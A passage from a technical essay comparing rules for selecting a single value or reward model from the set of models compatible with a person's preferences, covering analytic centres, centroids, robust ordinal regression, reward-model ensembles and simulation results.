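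In the triangle, the budget requires d₁, 2d₂ and 3d₃ to add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. The slacks are then 1/3, 1/6 and 1/9, and the weights are (11/18, 5/18, 2/18). P is worth 0.611, so the assistant gives P.

The analytic centre's weakness is that it depends on the list of constraints as well as on the set they define. The calculation above includes only the three constraints that form the edges. ACUTA gives every monotonicity constraint its own slack, which here adds the terms log w₁ and log w₂. Neither constraint shrinks the triangle, because accuracy and clarity already have at least as much weight as brevity, but the extra terms move the centre to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

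An uninformative answer has a similar effect. The person's preference for (1, 0.5, 0) over (0, 0.5, 1) followed from the first two answers, so it left the triangle unchanged. If the analyst includes that answer's slack with the original three, the analytic centre moves to about (0.675, 0.242, 0.083).

### Averaging the models

UTA originally chose a model by averaging extreme solutions. For each criterion, the analyst finds a compatible model that gives it as much weight as possible and, in some versions, another that gives it as little as possible, then averages all of these models. This requires solving only a few linear programs, and the average is always compatible because the compatible set is convex.

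Siskos averages the three solutions in his transport example, which puts about 51% of the weight on price, 34% on time and 15% on comfort. If the RER closed, an agent trained on this average would take the metro, which scores 0.52, narrowly ahead of the tram at 0.51 and well ahead of the express at 0.34. The average thus resolves the disagreement between the price-heavy and time-heavy models without any new preference data from the traveller.

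In the triangle, the models with the greatest weight on accuracy, clarity and brevity are the three corners. Their average is (11/18, 5/18, 2/18), the same point as the analytic centre. If the models with the least weight on each are also included, the average is no longer unique, because brevity has zero weight along a whole edge and the software can return any point on it. Depending on that point, the average weight on accuracy is between 0.611 and 0.694. Wójcik and colleagues criticise the method more broadly for considering only extreme models. Several searches can also end at the same corner, which is then counted several times.

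The centroid avoids this by averaging every model in the set, each counted equally:

w̄ = (1 / volume of the set) × ∫ w dw

The centroid of any triangle is the average of its corners, so here it is again (11/18, 5/18, 2/18). For sets with more complicated shapes, the centroid and the average of the corners generally differ. The three rules agree in this example because of its geometry, so their agreement is not evidence that they are interchangeable.

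Computing the centroid exactly becomes impractical when there are many unknowns, so analysts estimate it by sampling. A common method is hit-and-run:

1. Start from any model inside the set.
2. Draw a random direction in which to change the weights, keeping their sum at 1.
3. Work out how far the model can move each way along that line before it violates a constraint.
4. Pick a point uniformly at random between those two limits, move there and repeat.

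Suppose the current model is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the random direction trades accuracy against clarity. The accuracy weight can fall to 0.4, where it equals clarity, or rise to 0.6, where clarity equals brevity. The next model's accuracy weight is drawn uniformly from this range. After many steps, the visited points cover the set evenly, and their average approaches the centroid.

Wójcik and colleagues used 10,000 sampled models in an example that sorts European cities by environmental performance. With 10,000 independent samples from the triangle, the typical error in w₁ would be about 0.001, far too small to affect the choice between P and Q. Hit-and-run needs more steps for the same accuracy, because each point is close to the one before it. In a long, narrow set, the chain can take many steps to get from one end to the other.

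### Changes that leave the preferences alone

A selection rule should give the same result when the analyst describes the same preferences differently, for example by repeating an answer. If the analyst enters the first comparison twice, the analytic centre includes log d₁ twice, and d₁ gets half of the budget instead of a third. The weights move from (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) to about (0.708, 0.208, 0.083). The centroid stays the same because the compatible set hasn't changed.

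Repetition can also reverse the decision. Entering the second comparison five times moves the analytic centre to about (0.548, 0.405, 0.048), and the assistant switches from P to Q. Whether this is a fault depends on where the repeats come from. Agreement among five people who answered independently is evidence, which the centroid does not reflect. A row copied in a spreadsheet adds no evidence but still moves the analytic centre by the same amount.

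Another test is to change the units of a feature. Suppose the analyst records brevity from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, and keeps the score of a perfect answer at 1. The weight on brevity then has to be twice as large to represent the same preferences. This stretches the triangle in one direction, so the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it now represents a different model. In the original units, the new centre is about (0.598, 0.305, 0.098), which favours P. The centroid moves with the triangle, so it still represents the same model. The analytic centre does too, because doubling a slack only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms.

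The table shows the value of P under each rule. In the last column, the analyst enters brevity as two features that always have the same value, such as word count and reading time. Their combined weight replaces w₃.

| Rule | Original description | Second comparison entered five times | Brevity recorded from 0 to 0.5 | Brevity entered as two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTAMP1 | 0.667 (P) | 0.667 (P) | 0.667 (P) | 0.667 (P) |
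| Common margin | 0.500 (Q) | 0.500 (Q) | 0.556 (P) | 0.444 (Q) |
| Largest-ball centre | 0.545 (Q) | 0.545 (Q) | 0.598 (P) | 0.484 (Q) |
| Analytic centre | 0.611 (P) | 0.548 (Q) | 0.611 (P) | 0.542 (Q) |
| Centroid | 0.611 (P) | 0.611 (P) | 0.611 (P) | 0.542 (Q) |

UTAMP1 looks the most stable, but it passes the two tests that involve brevity only because it gives brevity no weight. It is also sensitive to the size of the difference between the compared options, which the table doesn't cover.

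The last column matters most for UTA. UTA's unknowns are already amounts of value, so converting fares from euros to cents does not change the result. But if the analyst adds a breakpoint to a curve, one unknown step becomes two, much as brevity became two features. A large total can be divided between two steps in more ways than a small one can, so the average shifts towards models in which that part of the curve rises more. The analyst chooses the number of breakpoints, and the person who ranked the options may not know about that choice.

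### Why optimise the average reward

The arguments for UTAMP1, the largest ball and the analytic centre are about how well a model fits inside the constraints. The centroid also has a justification in terms of the decisions that follow from it. Write Φ(π) for the expected feature totals under a policy π, so that its expected return under weights w is w · Φ(π). If w is uncertain, then

average of (w · Φ(π)) = w̄ · Φ(π)

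where w̄ is the average of w. A policy that is optimal for the average reward therefore has the highest average return across all the models. If each model in the set is equally likely to be the true one, that average reward is the centroid. In the triangle, P is worth 0.611 on average and Q is worth 0.55, so an assistant that follows the largest-ball centre gives up 0.061 on average.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it as it observes the expert's actions. They define a policy's loss as how far its value falls below that of the best policy for the true reward. The best achievable value depends on the true reward but not on the learner's policy, so minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising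 the expected value. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem with the mean reward, instead of searching for a policy that does well across thousands of rewards.

They also consider a learner that only wants to estimate the reward accurately. If the penalty is the squared error, the mean reward is both the best estimate and the best reward to optimize, provided that average performance is what matters and the probabilities are right. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best estimate is the median, but the mean is still the best reward to optimize.

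The argument holds even if the reward isn't a weighted sum of features, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward function even when a neural network computes that function. With several networks, one averages the rewards they assign to each outcome, not their parameters. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't affect the result, because the penalty doesn't depend on which reward is true.

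*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the result to policies that must work in a new environment or keep within a cost limit. Lazzati and Metelli see averaging as a compromise between picking an arbitrary compatible reward, which can fail to generalise, and preparing for the worst one, which can be too cautious. They derive the centroid exactly for several models of behaviour, using a bounded part of the compatible set. If the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, the rescaled average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for every other action there. In states the expert never visited, all actions get the same reward.

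Averaging removes everything about the expert's goals that the demonstrations did not settle, leaving a reward for copying the expert. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. Under the resulting policy, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited, even though those actions now led somewhere else.

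An answer with a good average can also do badly under some of the models. P is the worse answer under about 39% of the models in the triangle, and at equal weights it is worth only 0.33. It still scores higher at the centroid because its gains under the other models are larger.

### Uniform over what?

The case for the centroid depends on treating the models in the set as equally likely, and that depends on how the analyst describes them. The triangle fixes the scale of the rewards by making the weights add up to 1. An analyst could equally well set the weight on accuracy to 1 and measure the other two against it. The compatible models are then those with

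1 ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0

Each of these is a multiple of a model in the original triangle and makes the same choices as that model. But the average of the new set is (1, 2/3, 1/3). P is now worth 1 and Q is worth 1.1 (0.55 × 2), so the assistant gives Q.

The new description changes the average in two ways. It multiplies the scores of models near equal weights by up to three, so they have more influence on the total, and it spreads those models over a larger share of the set. P is better under 61% of the models in the original description but only 33% in the new one. The person's answers give no reason to prefer either description.

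This problem arises when a transformation stretches some parts of the set more than others, or when the analyst adds unknowns, as when brevity became two features. Changing a feature's units does not cause it, because that stretches every part of the set by the same factor. If the compatible set is unbounded, the analyst has to make a choice of this kind, because no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite volume.

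Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a fixed range of rewards when nothing else is known about them. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior can still favour some policies over others. With every reward between −1 and 1, they measure the volume of the set of rewards that make each policy optimal. In some environments, two policies get different volumes, so the prior makes one more likely than the other to be the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli propose limiting the values of states and the value lost by choosing a worse action, instead of the rewards themselves, so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume.

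This makes the distribution uniform in a sense that matters for behaviour, but the set now depends on the environment, and the volumes may be unequal again in the new environment where the agent has to act. Lazzati and Metelli use the distribution as a mathematical device for weighting the policies equally, and do not claim that real experts' rewards follow it.

Sometimes the analyst knows something about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir point out that in many real problems most states have almost no reward, so a distribution concentrated near zero is appropriate. In planning problems, a few goal states may have high rewards and the rest low ones, so they suggest a distribution with peaks at both ends. The argument for optimising the mean reward holds for any of these distributions, but the mean is no longer the centroid of the compatible set.

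## Rules built on what the admissible models agree about

Each rule for picking a central model forces a choice between P and Q that the person's comparisons don't settle. Greco and colleagues' method, UTA-GMS, instead keeps all the compatible models and looks for conclusions that hold in every one.

### Necessary and possible preference

One option is necessarily preferred to another if every compatible model scores it at least as high. It is possibly preferred if at least one compatible model does. Two linear programs are enough to check a pair:

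d(a, b) = the minimum of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set
D(a, b) = the maximum of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set

Option a is necessarily preferred to b if d(a, b) ≥ 0, and possibly preferred if D(a, b) ≥ 0. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) tests for necessary preference by adding the requirement that b scores higher than a and checking whether any model remains as a counterexample.

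The gap for P and Q is w₁ − 0.55. It ranges from −0.22, at equal weights, to 0.45, when accuracy has all the weight. Each answer is therefore possibly preferred to the other, and neither is necessarily preferred.

A third answer, R = (0.3, 0.3, 0.9), is short but neither accurate nor clear. Q leads R by 0.25 − 0.6w₃. The weight on brevity, w₃, cannot exceed one-third, so this lead is at least 0.05 and Q is necessarily preferred. Before the person answered any questions, an option was necessarily preferred only if it was at least as good on every feature. Q is worse than R on brevity, so the preference for Q became necessary only through the person's comparisons.

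Necessary preference is transitive, so an analyst can draw it as a ranking with some pairs left unordered. Possible preference is not transitive. For example, R is possibly preferred to P, and P to Q, because some models rank R above P and others rank P above Q, but no model ranks R above Q.

With UTA-GMS, the analyst also doesn't have to choose breakpoints, which is one of the arbitrary choices that affect the centroid. This is because the method allows any curve that never falls, and its unknowns are the heights of the curves at the performances that occur. The compatible set is therefore larger than in UTA, so the number of necessary preferences either stays the same or falls.

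A new comparison can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones. In an invented example from Greco and colleagues, a chief executive ranks four candidates he has interviewed for a sales post. He then adds two he has not met, and no additive function fits the longer ranking. Dropping one of the two restores consistency. The method then gives him two partial rankings, one based only on his confident judgements and a fuller one that also uses his tentative judgement about the remaining candidate he has not met, so he can see which conclusions depend on that judgement.

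### The share of models behind each conclusion

A single compatible model that ranks a pair the other way is enough to prevent a necessary preference, however unusual that model is. R beats P only when the weights are close to equal, but this is enough to leave the pair as undecided as P and Q. Stochastic acceptability analysis distinguishes such cases by sampling the compatible set and reporting the share of models that support each conclusion. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021), in *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices*, call the share that ranks one option above another a pairwise winning index, and combine these shares into a single score for each option. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) estimates the shares from 100,000 sampled sets of weights.

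P's 61% share against Q is the fraction of the triangle's area that the line w₁ = 0.55 cuts off at the accuracy corner. The line crosses one edge 90% of the way along from that corner and the other 67.5% of the way along, so the fraction is 0.9 × 0.675 ≈ 0.61.

| Pair | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Share of models favouring the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over Q | −0.22 | 0.45 | 61% |
| P over R | −0.17 | 0.70 | 91% |
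| Q over R | 0.05 | 0.25 | 100% |

Like the centroid, these shares depend on how the analyst defines a uniform distribution over the models. The necessary and possible preferences don't depend on that choice, because rescaling a model doesn't change which option it scores higher.

### One function to show the decision maker

Greco and colleagues wanted to spare people from choosing among value functions, but analysts soon went back to looking for a single one. Wójcik and colleagues report that some users found it hard to make sense of infinitely many models. An analyst can show a person a single function, and the person can see how much each criterion counts and how far apart the options are, and object if something looks wrong.

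*Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* derives such a function from the necessary and possible preferences. The function should show a wide gap where one option is necessarily preferred and a narrow gap where the models disagree. The decision maker can rank these targets or ask for a compromise. In the first case, the analyst solves two programs in sequence:

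1. Maximise the smallest gap among the necessary preferences.
2. Without reducing that gap, minimise the largest gap among the undecided pairs.

The compromise uses one program, which maximises the margin by which every necessary gap exceeds every undecided gap.

Wójcik and colleagues review an existing rule that finds which option most sampled models favour in each pair, then chooses the model whose smallest gap in the majority's direction is largest. They also propose rules that choose the model whose conclusions have the most support, measured by multiplying the shares of sampled models that agree with each one. Many models can tie on this measure, so a second step picks the one with the most nearly equal weights.

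Wójcik and colleagues designed their rules for sorting options into classes, but the same ideas work for pairs. The table applies all four rules to the two pairs the person compared and the three pairs formed by P, Q and R.

| Rule | Weights | P's lead over Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen necessary gaps, then narrow undecided ones | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.075 | P |
| Compromise between the two | (0.48, 0.34, 0.18) | −0.07 | Q |
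| Widen every gap in the majority's direction | (0.775, 0.225, 0) | 0.225 | P |
| Best-supported conclusions, then nearly equal weights | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | just above 0 | P |

The first two rules use the same necessary and possible preferences but recommend different answers. The last two both use the 61% majority for P, but the third rule gives P a large lead over Q and the fourth gives it almost none. Under the third rule, P's lead over Q is nearly as large as Q's 0.25 lead over R, although every model ranks Q above R and 39% rank Q above P.

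This may be acceptable for a person reading a chart, because the analyst can explain that a small gap means the models disagree. The function is riskier as a reward model, because a policy trained on it would treat a small gap as a small difference in value, when the true difference could be large in either direction.

### A few functions instead of one

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021), in *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding*, propose showing the decision maker a small set of functions. Every function must respect all the strict necessary preferences. For each undecided pair, at least one function must favour one option and at least one must favour the other.

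To build the set, they first find a compatible function that covers as many of the undecided preferences as possible, counting each direction separately. They remove the covered preferences and repeat until none are left. A second program then finds the smallest number of functions needed to cover all the undecided preferences, and a third chooses that many functions with the clearest gaps.

Their example compares democracy in ten countries on five criteria, using scores from the Economist Intelligence Unit. An analyst ranks Malaysia above Mongolia, Singapore above Timor-Leste, and the Philippines above Papua New Guinea. These three judgements and the monotonicity of the criteria settle 22 of the 45 pairs. The first procedure covers the other 23 with four functions, and the second program shows that three are enough.

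Malaysia and Singapore are an undecided pair. In one of the final three functions, Malaysia ranks higher solely because of its score for political participation (4.44 against Singapore's 2.78). In another, Singapore ranks higher solely because of its score for the functioning of government (7.50 against Malaysia's 5.71). The decision maker can therefore see why the functions disagree and say which difference matters more.

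For P, Q and R, two functions are enough. Weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give the order P, Q, R, and weights of (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) give Q, R, P. The second order holds in only 9% of the triangle, but a person shown the two functions side by side couldn't tell that. Some of the functions can also be extreme, such as one of the first four in the democracy example, which puts more than 99% of all value on the rise in a country's electoral score from 9.17 to 9.58.

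### Ensembles that abstain or ask

In reward learning, the nearest equivalent to a compatible set is an ensemble, a handful of reward models that usually differ in their random starting points or training data. Researchers often train a policy on the ensemble's average or minimum score. They can also use disagreement among the models to decide when not to trust the score.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts to predict which of two responses is better. They used a language model in place of a human judge. The ensemble's average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of test comparisons where the five predictions varied least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they varied most. Disagreement was still only a moderate guide to error. Given one comparison that the ensemble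 got wrong and one that it got right, the wrong one had the higher variance about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A training system can respond to disagreement by abstaining. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with two automated judges that rate each response. The training method generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judges' ratings of a response differ by more than a set threshold, the system replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses, so the response is neither reinforced nor discouraged. The developer has to choose this threshold, whereas a necessary preference needs none.

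Relying on a single language model to notice that a question is undecided is less promising. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given too little information to determine a preference made hidden assumptions, for example by completing a partial list in alphabetical order. Offering an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in only some settings.

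The system can also ask the person another question. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common rule based on uncertainty is to ask about the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the ensemble. If a share s of the models favours one option, that variance is s(1 − s). It is 0.24 for P and Q, 0.08 for P and R, and zero for Q and R, so the system asks the person to compare P and Q. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead chooses the question expected to reveal the most about the reward weights, and allows for the chance that the person overlooked some features when answering.

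The evidence that such questions help is mixed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, instead used a single network that estimates its own uncertainty. Sending its least certain comparisons to a slower, more accurate language-model judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number chosen at random.

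Xu and colleagues avoided ensembles of ordinary reward models partly because comparisons don't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. One model can therefore score every response to a prompt five points higher than another model does and still agree exactly on the preferences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of each response's raw score, which would count this offset as uncertainty unless training kept the models on a common scale. Comparing the models' score differences within each prompt avoids the problem.

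### What agreement among a few networks leaves open

Agreement among five networks is much weaker evidence than a necessary preference. If the networks were independent random draws from the triangle, all five would put P above R about 63% of the time, even though the person's comparisons leave that pair undecided. More generally, if five such draws all favour the same option, up to 45% of models could still favour the other, at the 95% confidence level. The linear program avoids this problem by searching directly for the model that disagrees most.

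Trained networks are not random draws from the compatible set either, because they usually share an architecture and a training method, and often most of their parameters. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, every member is a small network on top of the same frozen language model. If that language model has discarded some property of a response, no member can reward or penalise that property. Members of such an ensemble can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) added nine reward outputs to a partly trained reward model and found that identically trained outputs gave different scores to the same responses. But this shows only how much the outputs vary when they all use the same features.

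Formenti and colleagues found that flagging the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most can miss many of its errors. They trained two language models to write pairs of responses, one to reduce the ensemble's disagreement and the other to increase it. They flagged a pair if the ensemble disagreed about it enough to have put it in the top tenth before this training. The ensemble's average was wrong on 29.7% of the flagged pairs, compared with 19.4% of all the new pairs, but about half of its errors were on pairs that were not flagged.

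Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. Write each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error:

score of judge j = q + eⱼ

Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every judge's error changes neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges. If all the judges overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were better by that amount.

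Shared errors can even make an ensemble look more trustworthy. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, and no other consistent differences between them, then:

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ)
variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ)

With five judges and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8σ² and the variance of the average's error is 0.2σ². If the correlation between errors rises to 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.08σ², while the variance of the average's error grows to 0.92σ². A system that abstains or asks only when its judges disagree would therefore abstain or ask least often when their average is least reliable.

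Necessary preference can also be wrong when all the compatible models share an error, because it covers only models in the chosen family. If the person cares about politeness and the analyst has left it out of the models, every compatible model may prefer the ruder answer. Detecting such an error takes further assumptions or evidence from outside the set, such as a new human judgement on that pair of answers.

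## How the rules perform with simulated decision makers

The triangle shows that selection rules differ on P and Q, but not which rule is right, because nobody knows the person's true weights. Simulations avoid this problem by replacing the person with a value function that the researcher draws at random. The researcher uses the function to answer a few questions, gives each rule only those answers, and then compares the rule's choice with the function. Wójcik and colleagues did this for sixteen rules on 19,200 invented problems.

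### Sorting thirty cities

In these problems the person sorts options into ordered classes instead of ranking them. UTADIS, the sorting version of UTA, gives each option an additive score and separates the classes by thresholds. If the person puts option a in class k, then

tₖ₋₁ ≤ U(a) < tₖ

The thresholds are also unknown, so each member of the compatible set consists of a value function and its thresholds. The sorting version of UTAMP1 keeps every example's score as far as possible from the thresholds of its class.

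Wójcik and colleagues first illustrate the rules on 30 European cities, rated from 0 to 10 on carbon dioxide emissions, energy, water management, and waste and land use. A random value function sorts the cities into three classes of ten. Three cities from each class serve as examples: Oslo, Vienna and London from the best, Rome, Budapest and Dublin from the middle, and Riga, Warsaw and Zagreb from the worst. Each rule then classifies the other 21 cities.

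Most of the sixteen rules are sorting versions of ones described above. The others are:

- Smallest rise alone: maximise the smallest rise on any segment of any curve, which is UTAMP2 without its concern for the gaps between examples.
- Highest total score: choose the compatible model that gives the examples the highest total score.
- Lowest total score: choose the one that gives them the lowest.
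- Near-linear: choose the model whose largest change of slope between neighbouring segments is smallest.

The total-score rules borrow from data envelopment analysis, a method for comparing the efficiency of organisations, in which an analyst can choose weights that make the other organisations look as efficient or as inefficient as possible. The case for the near-linear rule is that simple functions should generalise better. Zhou and colleagues extend this idea by also penalising the number of criteria a function uses.

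The table gives the weights that some of the rules chose for the cities.

| Rule | Carbon dioxide | Energy | Water | Waste and land | Cities misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden function | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.29 | – |
| Analytic centre | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Centroid | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Largest ball | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 4 |
| UTAMP1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 5 |
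| UTAMP2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Best-supported placements | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Gaps in the majority's direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Highest total score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5 |
| Lowest total score | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Near-linear | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.64 | 4 |

All of these models reproduce the nine examples perfectly, but their weight on water ranges from 0 to 1. The near-linear rule selected a model with perfectly straight curves, but straightness doesn't determine how much each criterion should count, and this model gives water a weight of 0.

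The number of misplaced cities is a poor guide to the weights. The rule that widens gaps in the majority's direction misplaced only Helsinki, although its model depends entirely on waste and land use. That model gives nearly full value to any city that reaches 5 out of 10, and its two thresholds are less than 0.00001 apart. The model sorts these cities well, but its scores do not usefully show how much better one city is than another.

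### Nineteen thousand problems

One example with 21 test cities can't rank the rules, so Wójcik and colleagues generated each simulated problem as follows:

1. Generate two pools of 1,000 options and a random additive value function.
2. Set the thresholds so that each class takes a fixed share of the first pool, such as 30%, 40% and 30% when there are three classes.
3. Draw the examples from the first pool, with the same number from each class, and ten test options per class from the second.
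4. Give the examples to each rule and count how many test options it places in the same class as the hidden function does.

The simulations used two to five classes, three to nine criteria, one, three or five straight segments per curve, and three to ten examples per class. These settings made 192 combinations, with 100 problems for each. The table shows the share of test options that each rule placed in the correct class. Random guessing would score about 0.32 overall.

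| Rule | All problems | 3 examples per class | 10 examples per class | 3 criteria | 9 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 0.831 | 0.771 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.790 |
| Centroid | 0.813 | 0.746 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.765 |
| Best-supported placements | 0.812 | 0.744 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.763 |
| Largest ball | 0.810 | 0.742 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.765 |
| UTAMP1 | 0.790 | 0.707 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
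| UTAMP2 | 0.776 | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.729 |
| Average of extreme models | 0.770 | 0.670 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.721 |
| Gaps in the majority's direction | 0.757 | 0.676 | 0.824 | 0.814 | 0.711 |
| Smallest rise alone | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| Necessary gaps, in two steps | 0.729 | 0.640 | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.670 |
| Necessary gaps, compromise | 0.724 | 0.635 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.664 |
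| Near-linear | 0.710 | 0.611 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.650 |
| Highest total score | 0.678 | 0.588 | 0.760 | 0.775 | 0.600 |
| Lowest total score | 0.675 | 0.586 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.602 |

The table leaves out two variants of the best-supported rule, which both scored 0.811.

The analytic centre's lead over the centroid is very unlikely to be chance, given the number of problems, but it is small, averaging less than one extra test option placed correctly per problem. The gap between the central rules and the total-score rules is much larger. The analytic centre was more accurate with three examples per class than the highest-total rule was with ten.

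The choice of rule matters most when the compatible set is large. The analytic centre's lead over UTAMP1 shrinks from 0.064 with three examples per class to 0.024 with ten, and grows from 0.029 with three criteria to 0.052 with nine. But an analyst who can get more examples may gain more from them than from a better rule. UTAMP1 with five examples per class scored 0.777, slightly above the analytic centre with three.

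Averaging the extreme models worked well with straight curves (0.850) but poorly with five segments per curve (0.703). This is because each search raises or lowers only the top of a curve, which determines the whole curve if it is straight but does not determine the middle if it has several segments.

The table is slightly unfair to the near-linear rule because Wójcik and colleagues didn't run it on the problems with straight curves, which were the easiest. On the remaining problems it scored 0.710, while the two rules based on necessary preferences averaged 0.698 and 0.691.

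Two rules that classify options with similar accuracy can also differ a lot in how accurately they score them. The average error in a test option's score was 0.050 for the analytic centre and 0.055 for the centroid, but 0.092 for the best-supported rule. The larger error would matter to someone who needs to know how much better one option is than another, but not to someone who needs only the classes.

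### Why necessary preferences gave so little guidance

The rules based on necessary preferences, which hold in every compatible model, have low accuracy. Wójcik and colleagues explain that there are often too few of these preferences to guide the choice of a model.

Many of the necessary preferences also only repeat the examples, because every example from a higher class is necessarily preferred to every example from a lower one. Widening the gaps in the necessary preferences therefore mostly widens the gaps between the examples, which UTAMP1 already does. On average, the two-step rule's value functions were exactly as far from the hidden ones as UTAMP1's were.

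The two-step rule was still 0.06 less accurate, and the thresholds seem to be the reason. UTAMP1 chooses the thresholds and the value function together. The two-step rule chooses only the function, and the analyst then places each threshold midway between the examples on either side. For the 30 cities, both rules chose the same value function, but the two-step rule's thresholds were about 0.05 lower, so it put Bratislava in the top class as well as the five cities that UTAMP1 had misplaced.

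### Agreement with the compatible set

An analyst with a real client can count how many compatible models give the same recommendation as the rule, even though there is no hidden function to check the recommendation against. Wójcik and colleagues sampled 10,000 compatible models for each problem and measured the average share that put a test option in the same class as the rule did.

On this measure the best-supported rule scored 0.898, the centroid 0.897, the largest ball 0.862 and the analytic centre 0.845. The best-supported rule scored highest because it is designed to maximise almost exactly this quantity, and it achieved the highest possible score in all but four of the 19,200 problems. The centroid is the average of the same models, so it usually agrees with the majority of them too.

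The hidden function can differ from most of the sampled models. In the city example, about 94% of them put Paris in the top class and 88% put Madrid there, but the hidden function puts both in the middle, so any rule that follows the majority gets both cities wrong. Even a nearly unanimous sample can miss models that fit the examples. The share of sampled models that put Lisbon in the bottom class rounds to 1.000, yet the lowest-total and near-linear models put it in the middle and still reproduce all nine examples.

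If each hidden function were a uniform random draw from the compatible set, it would agree with a rule about as often as the other compatible models do, so the rule's accuracy would roughly equal its agreement score. The next table compares each rule's accuracy with its agreement score.

| Rule | Accuracy, straight curves | Agreement, straight curves | Accuracy, five segments | Agreement, five segments |
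|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.837 |
| Centroid | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.775 | 0.913 |
| Best-supported placements | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.773 | 0.915 |
| Largest ball | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.779 | 0.875 |
| Highest total score | 0.733 | 0.731 | 0.648 | 0.649 |

When the curves have five segments, the sampled models support the centroid's placements 91% of the time, but those placements are right only 77% of the time. The two figures nearly match when the curves are straight.

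The likely cause is that adding breakpoints makes weights sampled from a uniform distribution more similar. With three criteria, no examples yet and straight curves, a sampled weight typically differs from one-third by about 0.24. With five segments per curve, each weight is the sum of five steps, and the typical difference falls to about 0.12. The hidden functions need not follow the same pattern, so the higher agreement is not a sign of reliability.

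Greater flexibility doesn't always raise agreement. In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, Wójcik (2024) also studied models that allow interactions between criteria and models whose curves can fall as well as rise. Among these, the more flexible models gave recommendations with less support.

### Ranking and choosing

The analytic centre led on sorting problems, but a different rule may be best when the person wants a ranking or a single option. Kadziński, Wójcik and Ciomek (2022) compared 35 methods on those tasks in a companion study, *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures*. Some of the methods pick one value function, while others derive a recommendation directly from the compatible set. Considering how often each option ranked at or near the top across the compatible models helped in choosing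 a single option. The best rankings came from methods that follow the most common positions or pairwise preferences.

Four of that study's seven measures test how well a method recovers the hidden preferences. The other three test how much support its recommendations have in the compatible set, which gives a built-in advantage to methods that follow the most common results.

The results also depend on how a method combines the shares of models that prefer one option to another. Arcidiacono and colleagues tested fifteen ways of turning these shares into a ranking, with 500 simulated people for each of twelve combinations of options and criteria. Each person valued options by a hidden weighted sum of the criteria and compared one randomly chosen option with all the others. The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

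With fifteen options and three criteria, ranking the options by the sum of their shares gave an average tau of 0.873, and ranking them by majority wins minus losses gave 0.874. Ranking by each option's largest share gave only 0.430. Every option that the person preferred to the reference option beats it in all the compatible models, so these options all have a largest share of 1 and tie. No method was best in every setting, but the differences among the better methods were small.

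### Conditions built into the simulations

In the sorting study, the hidden function always belongs to the family of models that the rules search and has the same number of breakpoints. The simulated people never make mistakes, and the test options come from a pool generated the same way as the examples. Wójcik and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work.

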